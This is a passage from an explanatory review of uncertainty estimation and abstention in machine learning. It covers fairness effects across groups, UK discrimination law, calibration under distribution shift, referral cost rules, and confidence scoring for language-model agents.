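Jones and colleagues proved that for a broad class of symmetric distributions, including the Gaussian, accuracy before any abstention determines what happens next. If it is at least 50%, accuracy rises steadily with the threshold. If it is lower, accuracy falls steadily. For Gaussian margins with a standard deviation of 1, the formula gives:

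| Average margin | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy with a threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% |

Abstention cuts the error rate by only a fifth for the group that starts at 60% accuracy, compared with nearly three-quarters for the group that starts at 84%.

Group B in the hospital also starts at 60%, but its accuracy falls, so its margins cannot have one of these symmetric shapes. Three-quarters of its errors are confident predictions. A shortcut can produce this pattern, because a network that relies on a scanner mark may be just as confident when the mark is misleading.

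Jones and colleagues tested ordinary networks on five data sets with known shortcuts. In one, the networks had to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead and miss patients who have fluid but no tube. Finding those patients matters most, since they may be undiagnosed and untreated.

As the networks abstained more, average accuracy rose on all five data sets. The worst-served group's accuracy fell on photographs of celebrities, where it started below 50%. On the X-rays and two other data sets, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others. On MultiNLI, the sentence-pair task, it rose from 65% to 75% when the model answered half of all cases, while the next-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%. Confidence from Monte Carlo dropout, an approximation to Bayesian averaging, gave similar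 results and did not remove these disparities.

For comparison, Jones and colleagues imagined a classifier that keeps the same numbers of right and wrong answers but picks them without regard to group. In the hospital example, it would keep 72% of the right answers and 64% of the wrong ones in each group, making it 91% accurate in group A and 63% in group B. The real networks did substantially worse than this for the worst-served group. To match it, that group would need more borderline cases per person than the other, by at least the ratio of their error rates, which is four times as many if the rates are 10% and 40%.

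Training with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) largely removed the harm. Group DRO minimises the loss of the group that is doing worst, instead of the average loss. It gave the groups similar accuracy before abstention, and abstention then improved accuracy for the worst-served group on all five data sets. Like the group-aware prior, it needs group labels during training.

### Who gets fewer answers

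Abstention also affects who gets an answer. In *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, O'Neill and Costello (2026) grouped people in a census data set whose recorded features were identical. They found that 37% of non-white people were in groups of 25 or fewer, compared with 9% of white people.

A Bayesian estimate is less certain for a small group. With a uniform prior, the estimated rate is 20% for a group of 3 people with no positive cases and 1% for a group of 100 with none, although the recorded rate is zero in both. A system that answers only when the estimate is below 10% would answer for the large group and abstain for the small one.

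O'Neill and Costello propose a classifier that classifies small sets based on the broader groups they belong to. It abstains only when the evidence rules out both answers, for example when exactly 50 of 100 identical people have the outcome. This should make abstention depend less on a set's size, but a small set that differs from its broader group could get the wrong answer.

A limit on each group's error rate does not guarantee equal service. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) notes that under the same limit, a group for which the model makes more errors will receive fewer answers.

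### Conflicting results on fairness measures

Researchers often measure fairness by how much some rate differs between groups. Statistical parity compares how often each group gets a positive prediction. Equalised odds compares the groups' true positive rates and false positive rates.

Rosenblatt and Witter (2024), in *FairlyUncertain*, tested abstention on five data sets about people, using ensembles of decision trees instead of neural networks. Abstaining on uncertain cases reduced errors but had no reliable effect on either gap. The table gives their results for predicting income from census data.

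| Method | Error rate | Statistical parity gap | Equalised odds gap | Cases answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 22% | 0.18 | 0.17 | 100% |
| Abstain at random | 22% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 88% |
| Abstain when models disagree | 19% | 0.19 | 0.16 | 89% |
| Abstain when the predicted probability is near 50% | 18% | 0.19 | 0.15 | 83% |
| Adjust thresholds for statistical parity | 23% | 0.03 | 0.14 | 100% |
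| Adjust thresholds for equalised odds | 23% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 100% |

Random abstention reduced the equalised odds gap as much as abstention based on the best uncertainty estimate, so the small improvement is not evidence that uncertainty helps. The statistical parity result is less troubling because, if incomes really differ between groups, even a perfect model would have a gap, and there is no reason to expect abstention to close it.

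Rosenblatt and Witter point out that their findings seem to contradict those of Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*. Cooper and colleagues trained 101 models on random resamples of the data and abstained when two randomly chosen models had less than a 75% chance of agreeing, so at least 87 of the 101 had to agree for the system to make a prediction. They report that almost every benchmark was close to fair without any method designed to improve fairness.

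The paper's own figures are more mixed. On an older census data set, the false negative rate fell from 11.6% to 7.6% for men and from 5.3% to 3.5% for women. The gap shrank from 6.3 points to 4.1, but men's rate was still about 2.2 times women's. On New York mortgage data, the rate fell from 10.1% to 3.3% for Hispanic applicants and from 9.4% to 2.2% for other applicants, so the gap, already tiny before any abstention, widened slightly from 0.7 points to 1.1. Much of the apparent fairness therefore comes less from abstention than from averaging results over many models, whose individual gaps vary widely.

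The models did badly on the cases where the system abstained. On the census data, the error rate was close to 40% on those cases and 8% on the rest. The system withheld more answers from men, which Cooper and colleagues consider arguably better than giving one group more arbitrary predictions. They also found that such differences were uncommon. Their argument depends on someone else making good decisions in the withheld cases.

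### How averaging divides its benefits

Averaging gives everyone an answer, and there is evidence that it helps the worst-served groups most. Ko, D'souza and colleagues (2023), in *FAIR-Ensemble*, averaged the predictions of 20 networks that differed only in the randomness of training. In the celebrity photographs, accuracy at recognising hair colour rose from 9.4% to 21.8% for blond men, a rare group, and from 92.0% to 94.0% overall. Ko and colleagues explain that the networks' predictions differ more often on hard cases, so averaging can correct more errors there.

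The advantage looks smaller when measured as the share of errors removed. Averaging removed about 14% of the errors on blond men, compared with 25% of all errors. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, one network design's accuracy rose from 50.7% to 58.3% on its ten worst classes and from 92.4% to 93.5% on its ten best. Averaging removed about 15% of the errors in each group of classes.

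Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, examined age, gender and race. They trained 1,000 networks, using two sets of face photographs, FairFace and UTKFace, and the CheXpert chest X-rays. The table shows, in percentage points, how an average of ten networks differed from a typical member. A positive change in a gap means that averaging reduced fairness. Equal opportunity is the part of equalised odds that concerns true positives.

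| Data and task | Groups | Performance | Statistical parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace, age | Men and women | +2.2 | +2.2 | +1.7 |
| UTKFace, age | Men and women | +1.5 | +1.7 | +1.5 |
| UTKFace, race | Young and old | +2.1 | +1.3 | +0.7 |
| FairFace, gender | Young and old | +1.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| CheXpert, no disease found | Young and old | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.8 |
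| CheXpert, no disease found | White and non-white | +0.5 | −0.2 | 0.0 |

Performance means accuracy for the faces and, for the X-rays, the chance that the model ranks a positive case above a negative one. Averaging always improved performance, but the largest changes in fairness were for the worse.

Averaging can widen the gap between groups without harming either. When the networks predicted age, averaging their predictions raised the true positive rate for men and left it about the same for women. False positives fell for both groups, and more for women. Under the fairness measures, some of these unequal gains count as unfair.

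Schweighofer and colleagues trace the effect to predictive diversity, which is the log of the networks' average probability for the right answer minus the average of their log probabilities for it. If two networks give the right answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the diversity is 0.04. If both give 0.7, it is zero and averaging them changes nothing.

The researchers tested this cause by making artificial groups from pictures of shirts and T-shirts. In one group, each input showed the same picture twice. In the other, each input showed two different pictures of the same kind of garment, so networks could reach their answers in different ways. Only the second group gained noticeably from averaging. When the researchers gradually replaced the extra picture with noise, both the diversity and the unequal benefit shrank.

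This cause can also explain why the two studies differ. Averaging helps a group when the networks make different mistakes on it, and that group may be the worst-served one or a better-served one.

To make the ensemble fairer, Schweighofer and colleagues tried giving some networks more weight than others, but this did not work reliably. Setting a separate decision threshold for each group worked much better. On the FairFace age task, it restored the ensemble's fairness to that of a typical member with no loss of accuracy. Ensembles suit this method because they are better calibrated than single networks, so a small change in the threshold has a predictable effect.

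### When withholding a prediction may be discrimination

Abstention can also create legal problems. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) analyses abstention under UK law, using consumer credit and reoffending prediction as examples. Suppose a lender's system hides its prediction whenever the entropy is above a limit, and a loan officer then decides without it. Predictions for applicants from groups with sparse or unreliable credit records will exceed that limit more often. Those applicants will wait longer, and their result will depend more on which officer they get.

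The Equality Act 2010 prohibits direct discrimination, which means treating people worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Sargeant and colleagues think an entropy limit is unlikely to qualify, because entropy depends on many things besides group membership. Indirect discrimination is more plausible. A court would ask three questions:

1. Does the lender apply a rule to everyone? The entropy limit is such a rule.
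2. Does the rule put a protected group at a particular disadvantage? Slower and less consistent decisions could be enough.
3. Is the rule a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim? Reducing mistakes is legitimate, but the lender would have to show that less discriminatory alternatives would not do.

Those alternatives include recalibrating the model and using different limits for different groups. Sargeant and colleagues prefer what they call selective friction, in which the officer always sees the prediction, with a yellow flag if it is uncertain. Everyone then goes through the same process, and no information is lost.

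Public bodies have a further duty to consider equality in advance. The Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to investigate whether its facial recognition software was biased, and the finding did not require proof of bias.

The argument for flags is mainly legal, and Sargeant and colleagues do not claim to have shown that flags improve decisions. An officer might treat a flag as a reason to refuse an applicant whom the model had rated a good risk. Sargeant and colleagues cite evidence that most human overrides are no better than random or favour people who are already advantaged. Flags may also become a formality. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, certain safeguards for automated decisions apply only when a decision has no meaningful human involvement, so a lender has an incentive to add a reviewer who simply approves the model's recommendations.

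Group B's main problem would remain, because the system would not flag the group's 30 confident errors. Institutions could also deliberately misuse uncertainty, citing it as an excuse for not serving people they would rather avoid, as *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns.

### When the worse-off group gains

Every group also tends to benefit from abstention when the groups have equal accuracy beforehand or when confidence is calibrated within each group. In the hospital example, suppose an engineer replaces the network's confidence with the actual success rate for each group. Group B's "confident" answers then get 50% and its "unsure" ones 75%, while group A's get 97.5% and 60%. With a cut-off of 70%, accuracy on the answered cases is 97.5% for group A and 75% for group B, so both improve, but the system refers 60 people from group B and only 20 from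 group A. Temperature scaling could not make this correction, even with a separate temperature for each group, because it cannot reverse the order of group B's confident and unsure answers.

Clinical results suggest that calibration matters. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) examined predictions of 25 medical conditions. Where the model was badly calibrated on patients who had the condition, usually the minority, withholding its least confident predictions helped little or made results worse.

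Better uncertainty estimates can help every group, though not equally. *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (2026) compared an uncertainty-aware model with an ordinary one, using a score for how well each ranks patients when it can withhold uncertain predictions. The score rose from 0.56 to 0.72 for patients aged 18 to 45, from 0.55 to 0.73 for those aged 45 to 60, and from 0.63 to 0.86 for older patients, who gained most even though they already had the highest score. Men and women gained about equally.

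The final result also depends on who handles the referred cases. In the original example, the hospital refers 20 people from group A and 40 from group B.

| Accuracy of the radiologist on referred cases | Right decisions, group A | Right decisions, group B |
|---|---|---|
| No referral | 90 | 60 |
| 70% | 92 | 58 |
| 90% | 96 | 66 |
| 100% | 98 | 70 |

The withheld answers were right 75% of the time for group B and 60% for group A, so each group gains only if the radiologist is right more often than that. Even with a perfect radiologist, group B would still have 30 errors, because the system never refers those cases.

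Referral can also make human judgment worse. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that three standard methods refer rare classes disproportionately. On chest X-rays, about 3% of the training images showed the condition, but methods set to refer a tenth of all cases referred 38–48% of those with the condition.

They then asked 226 people to classify 150 pictures of galaxies as smooth or not. Participants correctly classified 72% of the smooth galaxies when half the pictures were smooth, but only 62% when 90% were. Those who saw mostly non-smooth galaxies also did worse on the non-smooth ones. In the unbalanced conditions, the more times in a row participants had given the same answer, the more likely they were to switch to a wrong one, perhaps because they expected a more even mix. The participants were not experts and got no feedback, and the study varied the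 proportions of galaxy types, not of groups of people. It still casts doubt on the common assumption that a reviewer's accuracy does not depend on which cases the system refers.

Showing people a set of possible answers instead of withholding the prediction can have unequal effects too. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) reports experiments in which such sets usually made people more accurate, but helped less with groups on which the model was weaker. When the researchers adjusted the sets to contain the right answer equally often for every group, people were less accurate on some of those groups than they had been without help. In another task, two kinds of set had about the same average size for both groups, which benefited equally.

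## What a deployed system needs

The argument for Bayesian networks assumes that a person or procedure will act correctly on the uncertainty estimates. Before a hospital can use these estimates, it needs software, computing time and labelled scans to test the system on. After release, it has to detect whether the estimates have become unreliable. The medical and driving projects described below met some of these conditions, but they were tested only on archived scans and in simulators.

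### Software and computing time

Builders no longer have to write the methods from scratch. *probly* is a Python package as well as a benchmark. It makes an existing model uncertainty-aware, for example by copying it into an ensemble or inserting random layers. It then measures the uncertainty, applies a decision rule such as abstention, and scores the result. It works with PyTorch, scikit-learn and Flax, three common machine-learning libraries. Most of its developers work at MCML, a Munich research centre, whose *One Toolbox for Many Kinds of Uncertainty* (2026) reports that they used the package to compare about 20 methods.

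The developers say that practical use of such methods remains limited, which they attribute to scattered code and the lack of a standard way to compare methods. Another possible reason is that, in their benchmark, an ordinary single network was hard to beat when models could abstain on difficult photographs.

Computing time limits how many networks can contribute to each prediction. In the toy example, network C has a posterior probability of 0.2 and is the only one that classifies the lesion as malignant. Five random draws from the posterior miss C 33% of the time, ten miss it 11% of the time, and twenty miss it 1%. Missing C lowers the reported chance of error from the full average of 23.5% to between 5% and 10%.

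A hospital can often wait for twenty runs, but a car has to act on each camera image almost at once. Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, tested Bayesian networks that steer a car in the CARLA driving simulator. For each image, they estimated the decision confidence, which is the probability that a network drawn from the posterior would steer at nearly the same angle as the one chosen. The number of draws n has to satisfy

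n > log(2/γ) / (2θ²)

Here θ is the largest acceptable error in the estimate and γ is the chance of exceeding it. Estimating to within 0.05 of the true value with 95% confidence takes 738 draws per image. Accepting an error of 0.1 reduces this to 185.

Michelmore and colleagues made only the last few layers random, so the layers that process the image could run once per image while only the small final layers were repeated for each draw. But the draws don't reflect any uncertainty about what the earlier layers detect.

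### Labelled cases that resemble those in use

A builder needs held-out data to check whether a Bayesian model is calibrated, even though Bayesian averaging in theory needs none to achieve calibration. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) points out that anyone deploying a language model must first test its confidence scores on relevant data. The paper therefore uses the same labelled examples to train a simple classifier, which predicts whether an answer is right using the existing confidence scores and the model's record on similar questions. This classifier consistently did better than the scores alone. If a builder needs the labels anyway, a method that works without them has much less of an advantage.

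By contrast, the framework in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026), written at the Canadian bank CIBC, lists Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles and Bayesian networks as methods whose estimates a builder can use immediately, without measuring calibration error.

Recent work on brain tumours shows why this is risky. *Segmenting with confidence through uncertainty quantification for brain tumor imaging* (Guennoun, Nedelec and colleagues, 2026) describes networks trained on 1,655 MRI scans from 788 patients to outline meningiomas, the most common primary brain tumours. Doctors follow these tumours for years, so they need to know whether a change in measured volume is real growth or measurement error. Each system therefore gives a 95% interval for the volume. On 68 test scans from the same hospital, the intervals from Monte Carlo dropout contained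 the true volume only 66–72% of the time, depending on the dropout rate.

Guennoun and colleagues' own method did much better, at 93%. It uses five evidential networks with different architectures. For each small block of the scan, each network outputs two numbers that define a distribution over the probability that the block contains tumour. The method draws 1,000 probabilities per block from the five distributions. The lower end of the volume interval counts only blocks where almost all the draws exceed 0.5, and the upper end also counts blocks where a few do.

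Each of the five networks has fixed weights and learns to output its distribution directly, and the disagreement between them is that of an ensemble, so this is not strictly a posterior over weights. The method also does not guarantee that the interval contains the true volume 95% of the time, so the researchers had to measure how often it did. They found 93% coverage on 68 scans, which is compatible with a true coverage of anywhere from about 84% to 98%.

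Larger test sets are expensive because experts have to label them. Suppose a hospital wants 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the answers the system keeps are wrong. It needs 59 kept scans if the test finds no mistakes, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05, and 93 if it finds one. The same check for a group that makes up 2% of kept cases would need about 3,000 kept scans in total, unless the hospital collected extra scans from that group.

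### Tests under the shifts a builder expects

Guennoun and colleagues also tested their systems on 353 patients from a second hospital. The outlines remained accurate, with a typical overlap of 0.93 at both hospitals for the mixed ensemble, but that ensemble's intervals now contained the true volume only 72.8% of the time. This rate fell from 87% to 60.6% for an ensemble of five evidential networks with the same architecture, and to 17.6–20.7% for Monte Carlo dropout. Part of the drop may come from how the images were prepared, because the second hospital's images had the skull removed. Such differences are common in practice, and the overlap score alone would not have revealed that the intervals had become less reliable.

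An older benchmark, *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022), found the same pattern in eye disease. It trained networks on 35,126 American retina photographs to detect diabetic damage that threatens sight. The system refers the most uncertain cases to a doctor and diagnoses the rest. The benchmark tested it on further American photographs and on 2,929 from India, taken with different equipment. The table gives accuracy on the cases the system diagnoses itself.

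| Method | US, none referred | US, half referred | India, none referred | India, half referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 88.6% | 95.9% | 86.2% | 87.6% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.9% | 97.4% | 86.8% | 88.1% |
| Deep ensemble of three | 90.3% | 97.2% | 87.5% | 92.4% |
| Mean-field inference | 85.7% | 94.5% | 84.1% | 92.1% |

Referring half the patients to doctors at random would, on average, leave the model's accuracy on the rest unchanged. When dropout was used to estimate uncertainty, referring the most uncertain half cut the error rate by 71% on the American images but only 10% on the Indian ones. A clinic in India would therefore have paid doctors to examine half its patients with little improvement in the model's accuracy on the others.

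The standard test, which uses the AUC, would have missed this. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased eye gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Before referral, dropout's AUC was higher on the Indian images (94.0%) than on the American ones (91.4%). After half the Indian cases were referred to a doctor, its AUC on the rest fell to 87.4%. Band and colleagues describe most methods' uncertainty on these images as no better than random referral. Judging by the ensemble's accuracy, that is a little harsh on the ensemble, but it is fair for the ordinary network and dropout.

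Mean-field inference did unusually well on data from India, although it was the least accurate method in the table on data from the country where it was trained. But when the researchers trained it on cases no worse than moderate and tested it on severe ones, it missed many of them with high confidence. Dropout handled that shift best, reaching 100% accuracy with about half the cases referred. A builder who expects both new cameras and sicker patients needs to test under both kinds of shift.

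Michelmore and colleagues tested the effect of changing weather in a driving simulator. They trained their networks in clear midday conditions and estimated how often each kept the car within safe limits on a roundabout. Dropout was the only method with a perfect score in the training weather. It scored 0.87 across the other conditions excluding rain, and 0.58 with rain included. Mean-field inference scored 0.91 across all weather conditions. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo approximates the posterior most faithfully, but it scored 0.77 because its steering varied too widely.

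### A rule for acting on uncertainty

Suppose an error costs 20 and a referral costs 1, in whatever units the hospital uses. If the chance of error is p, keeping the case has an expected cost of 20p. Referral is cheaper when

20p > 1, or p > 5%

In the toy example, the estimated chance of error using network A alone is exactly 5%, so the hospital would be indifferent between keeping the case and referring it. Using the Bayesian average, the estimate is 23.5%, so keeping the case has an expected loss of 4.7 and referral is clearly better.

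The rule only works if the probabilities are right. If the model reports a 3% chance of error and the true chance is 10%, the system keeps the case at an expected cost of 2 when a referral would have cost 1. Underconfidence wastes money too. If the model reports 8% and the true chance is 2%, the hospital pays 1 for a referral when keeping the case would have had an expected cost of 0.4. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán et al., 2021) describes the same two failures for a cancer system with a 5% threshold. Overconfidence leads to unnecessary or missing treatment, and underconfidence takes up doctors' time with cases the system got right.

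They also suggest that for referral it may not matter which diagnosis the model favours, only how uncertain it is. That holds if both kinds of mistake carry the same loss. Suppose the loss is 100 for a missed cancer, 5 for an unnecessary biopsy and still 1 for a referral. A scan called benign with a 2% chance of cancer has an expected loss of 2, so the hospital should refer it. A scan called malignant with a 15% chance of being benign has an expected loss of 0.75, so the hospital should go ahead with the biopsy. Entropy is much higher for the second scan, so a rule based on entropy alone would get at least one of them wrong.

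In driving, averaging can itself produce a bad action. Michelmore and colleagues give the example of an obstacle in the middle of the road. If half the sampled networks steer left around it and half steer right, the average steering angle takes the car straight into it. Their controller uses the most probable angle instead, and acts on decision confidence as follows:

- Below 0.7, the car slows down and alerts the driver.
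- Below 0.6, it brakes and tells the driver to take over.
- If confidence is at least 0.7 but the sampled networks disagree strongly by another measure, it slows down.

With a parked car ahead in unfamiliar conditions, these rules raised the estimated probability of avoiding a collision from 0.00 to 0.90, with an error margin of 0.05. In familiar conditions, the self-driving car stayed safe and never stopped unnecessarily. The researchers chose the thresholds after watching how uncertainty rose in simulated approaches to an obstacle, so the test provides little evidence about hazards that nobody thought to simulate.

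### People who can handle the referred cases

The 5% threshold holds only if the radiologist is always right. If the radiologist errs on a fraction e of the referred cases, a referral costs 1 + 20e, and the threshold rises to 5% + e. With an error rate of 4%, the system should refer only cases with more than a 9% chance of error. Referring the case with a true 10% chance of error then saves just 0.2.

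The hospital also needs enough radiologists. Band and colleagues suggest measuring accuracy at every referral rate before release. A clinic can then find the referral rate it needs for, say, 95% accuracy, or the accuracy it will get if its doctors can see only 20% of patients. If the cost rule would refer more patients than the doctors can see, the clinic has to leave some of those cases to the model. On unfamiliar data, accuracy may be far lower than it was in those tests, as happened with the Indian photographs.

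A referral also has to arrive in time. In a later thesis from the driving project, *On the Role of Explainability and Uncertainty in Ensuring Safety*, Falconmore (2022) reports that a controller using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo began issuing warnings about 20 metres before a collision. At 50 km/h, a car covers that distance in 1.4 seconds. Hard automatic braking could stop it within about 14 metres on a dry road, but a driver who first has to look up and understand the situation would probably hit the obstacle.

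People who do have time can still misread the uncertainty, and even well-calibrated uncertainty can reduce trust if the display doesn't suit the decision. Bhatt and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that shows doctors a 95% interval for the stage of a patient's breast cancer. Many healthy patients' intervals would include early-stage cancer, so the doctors might conclude that the system is useless and always override it. A narrower interval that covers the middle half of the probability might work better for that task.

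Few user experiments resemble clinical work. Pesenti and colleagues tested non-experts who sorted galaxies, and the CLUE study tested graduate students in machine learning. Neither experiment shows how a radiologist at the end of a long shift would respond to a 23.5% chance of error.

### What builders of language models use

Posteriors over weights seem to play little part in deployed language models. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Origins of Stochasticity* that deployed models typically run on one fixed set of weights. All eleven Bayesian methods they survey need access to the model's weights, and seven also need training or fine-tuning. A company that rents a model through an online interface usually can't access the weights or train the model.

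Builders therefore tend to use other signals:

- the probabilities the model gives to the words it writes
- agreement between several answers to the same question
- the confidence the model states when asked
- the verdict of a second model or a trained classifier

To measure agreement, a program can group the answers by meaning and compute the entropy of the groups. In Pesaranghader and Li's example, four of five answers say that a bank's profit rose and one says that it did not, for an entropy of 0.50 nats. Five identical answers give zero, even if all five are wrong. Ou and colleagues tested 21 methods on question answering, mathematics and programming, and two measures of agreement did best overall. The answers come from a single network with random word choices, so their disagreement differs from uncertainty over the weights.

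Stated confidence is easier to obtain but less reliable. *PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark of language models as peer reviewers, asked models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Most models almost always answered 4 or 5, while human reviewers used the whole scale. Scores that barely vary are hard to separate with a threshold.

*Proxy Confidence* (Zhao and Pandey, 2026, Amazon) studied agents, which are language models that act by running code or calling other software. On difficult coding tasks, the probability that an agent stated higher confidence for a right action than for a wrong one was 0.598, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. Zhao and Pandey then had a second model read the same context and score the proposed action using its own word probabilities. The second model's score raised the figure to 0.825. When only the higher-scoring half of the actions went ahead without review, their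 accuracy rose by 5 to 30 percentage points. Returning the score to the agent also helped it complete more tasks.

*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) instead trains a small linear classifier on the internal activity of a model whose weights stay fixed. Both methods give a builder a score to set a threshold on, and neither needs a posterior.

Agents make calibration harder because they take many steps, and even perfect calibration at each step doesn't determine how often the whole run is right. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, each with a 95% chance of being right, and assigns each step that probability. If the errors are independent, all ten steps are right about 60% of the time. If the errors always occur together in the same runs, the figure is 95%, and if no run ever contains more than one error, it is 50%.

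In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested agents' stated confidence on real runs of up to 50 steps with four models. It did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps, where a mistake may already be hard to undo.

In practice, people still do most of the checking. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 74% of respondents relied on people to verify agents' outputs and 52% used a language model as a judge; many used both. Human review limits how much work an agent can do, which is the main reason to want a reliable confidence score.

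### Monitoring after release

When a system refers only uncertain scans to radiologists, the model's worst mistakes, the confident ones, go unnoticed. The hospital soon learns how often the model is wrong about the uncertain scans, but nobody rechecks the others. Some of the teams interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production* deal with this by sending low-confidence outputs to experts and also checking a random sample of high-confidence ones.

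The sample can be small. Suppose a system keeps 1,000 cases a day and an expert checks 20 of them at random. If the error rate among kept cases rises from 2% to 10%, perhaps because of a new scanner, the expert will find about 10 errors in five days instead of about 2. The hospital can then raise the referral rate or recalibrate the model while it investigates. Checking each patient group separately takes longer, because a small group contributes few cases to each day's sample.

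Rising uncertainty can also warn that the inputs have changed, without the need for labels. *probly* demonstrates this on a data stream, using decision trees that keep learning as new examples arrive. When the inputs changed abruptly, model uncertainty rose briefly and then fell as the trees learned about the new region. Data uncertainty stayed high because the new region was noisier. Most deployed networks do not keep learning, so their model uncertainty should stay high after such a change, if it rises at all. At the second hospital in the brain-tumour study, the dropout intervals missed the true volume about four times in five, so they had not widened enough. Random checks by experts are slower but do not depend on the model's uncertainty rising.

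Weather forecasts can be checked within days. AI models that produce a range of possible forecasts are already in operational use. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compared three of the leading models with the European weather centre's conventional ensemble of simulations, and found that the operational AI models improved tropical cyclone forecasts in several respects, with larger relative gains near cyclones than worldwide. This is good evidence that probabilistic AI can be useful outside the laboratory. However, the comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from modelling uncertainty over weights, and better forecasts do not necessarily lead to better evacuation decisions.

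The medical studies did not measure how their systems affect clinical practice. Band and colleagues used public archives of photographs, and Guennoun and colleagues say that the effect on radiologists' work and clinical decisions was beyond the scope of their study. A hospital could measure this effect by randomly assigning patients to ordinary AI assistance or to the same system with referral by uncertainty, then comparing missed tumours, unnecessary treatment and doctors' hours. A third group, with referral based on an ordinary network after temperature scaling, would show whether the Bayesian posterior improves results enough to justify the extra computing time.
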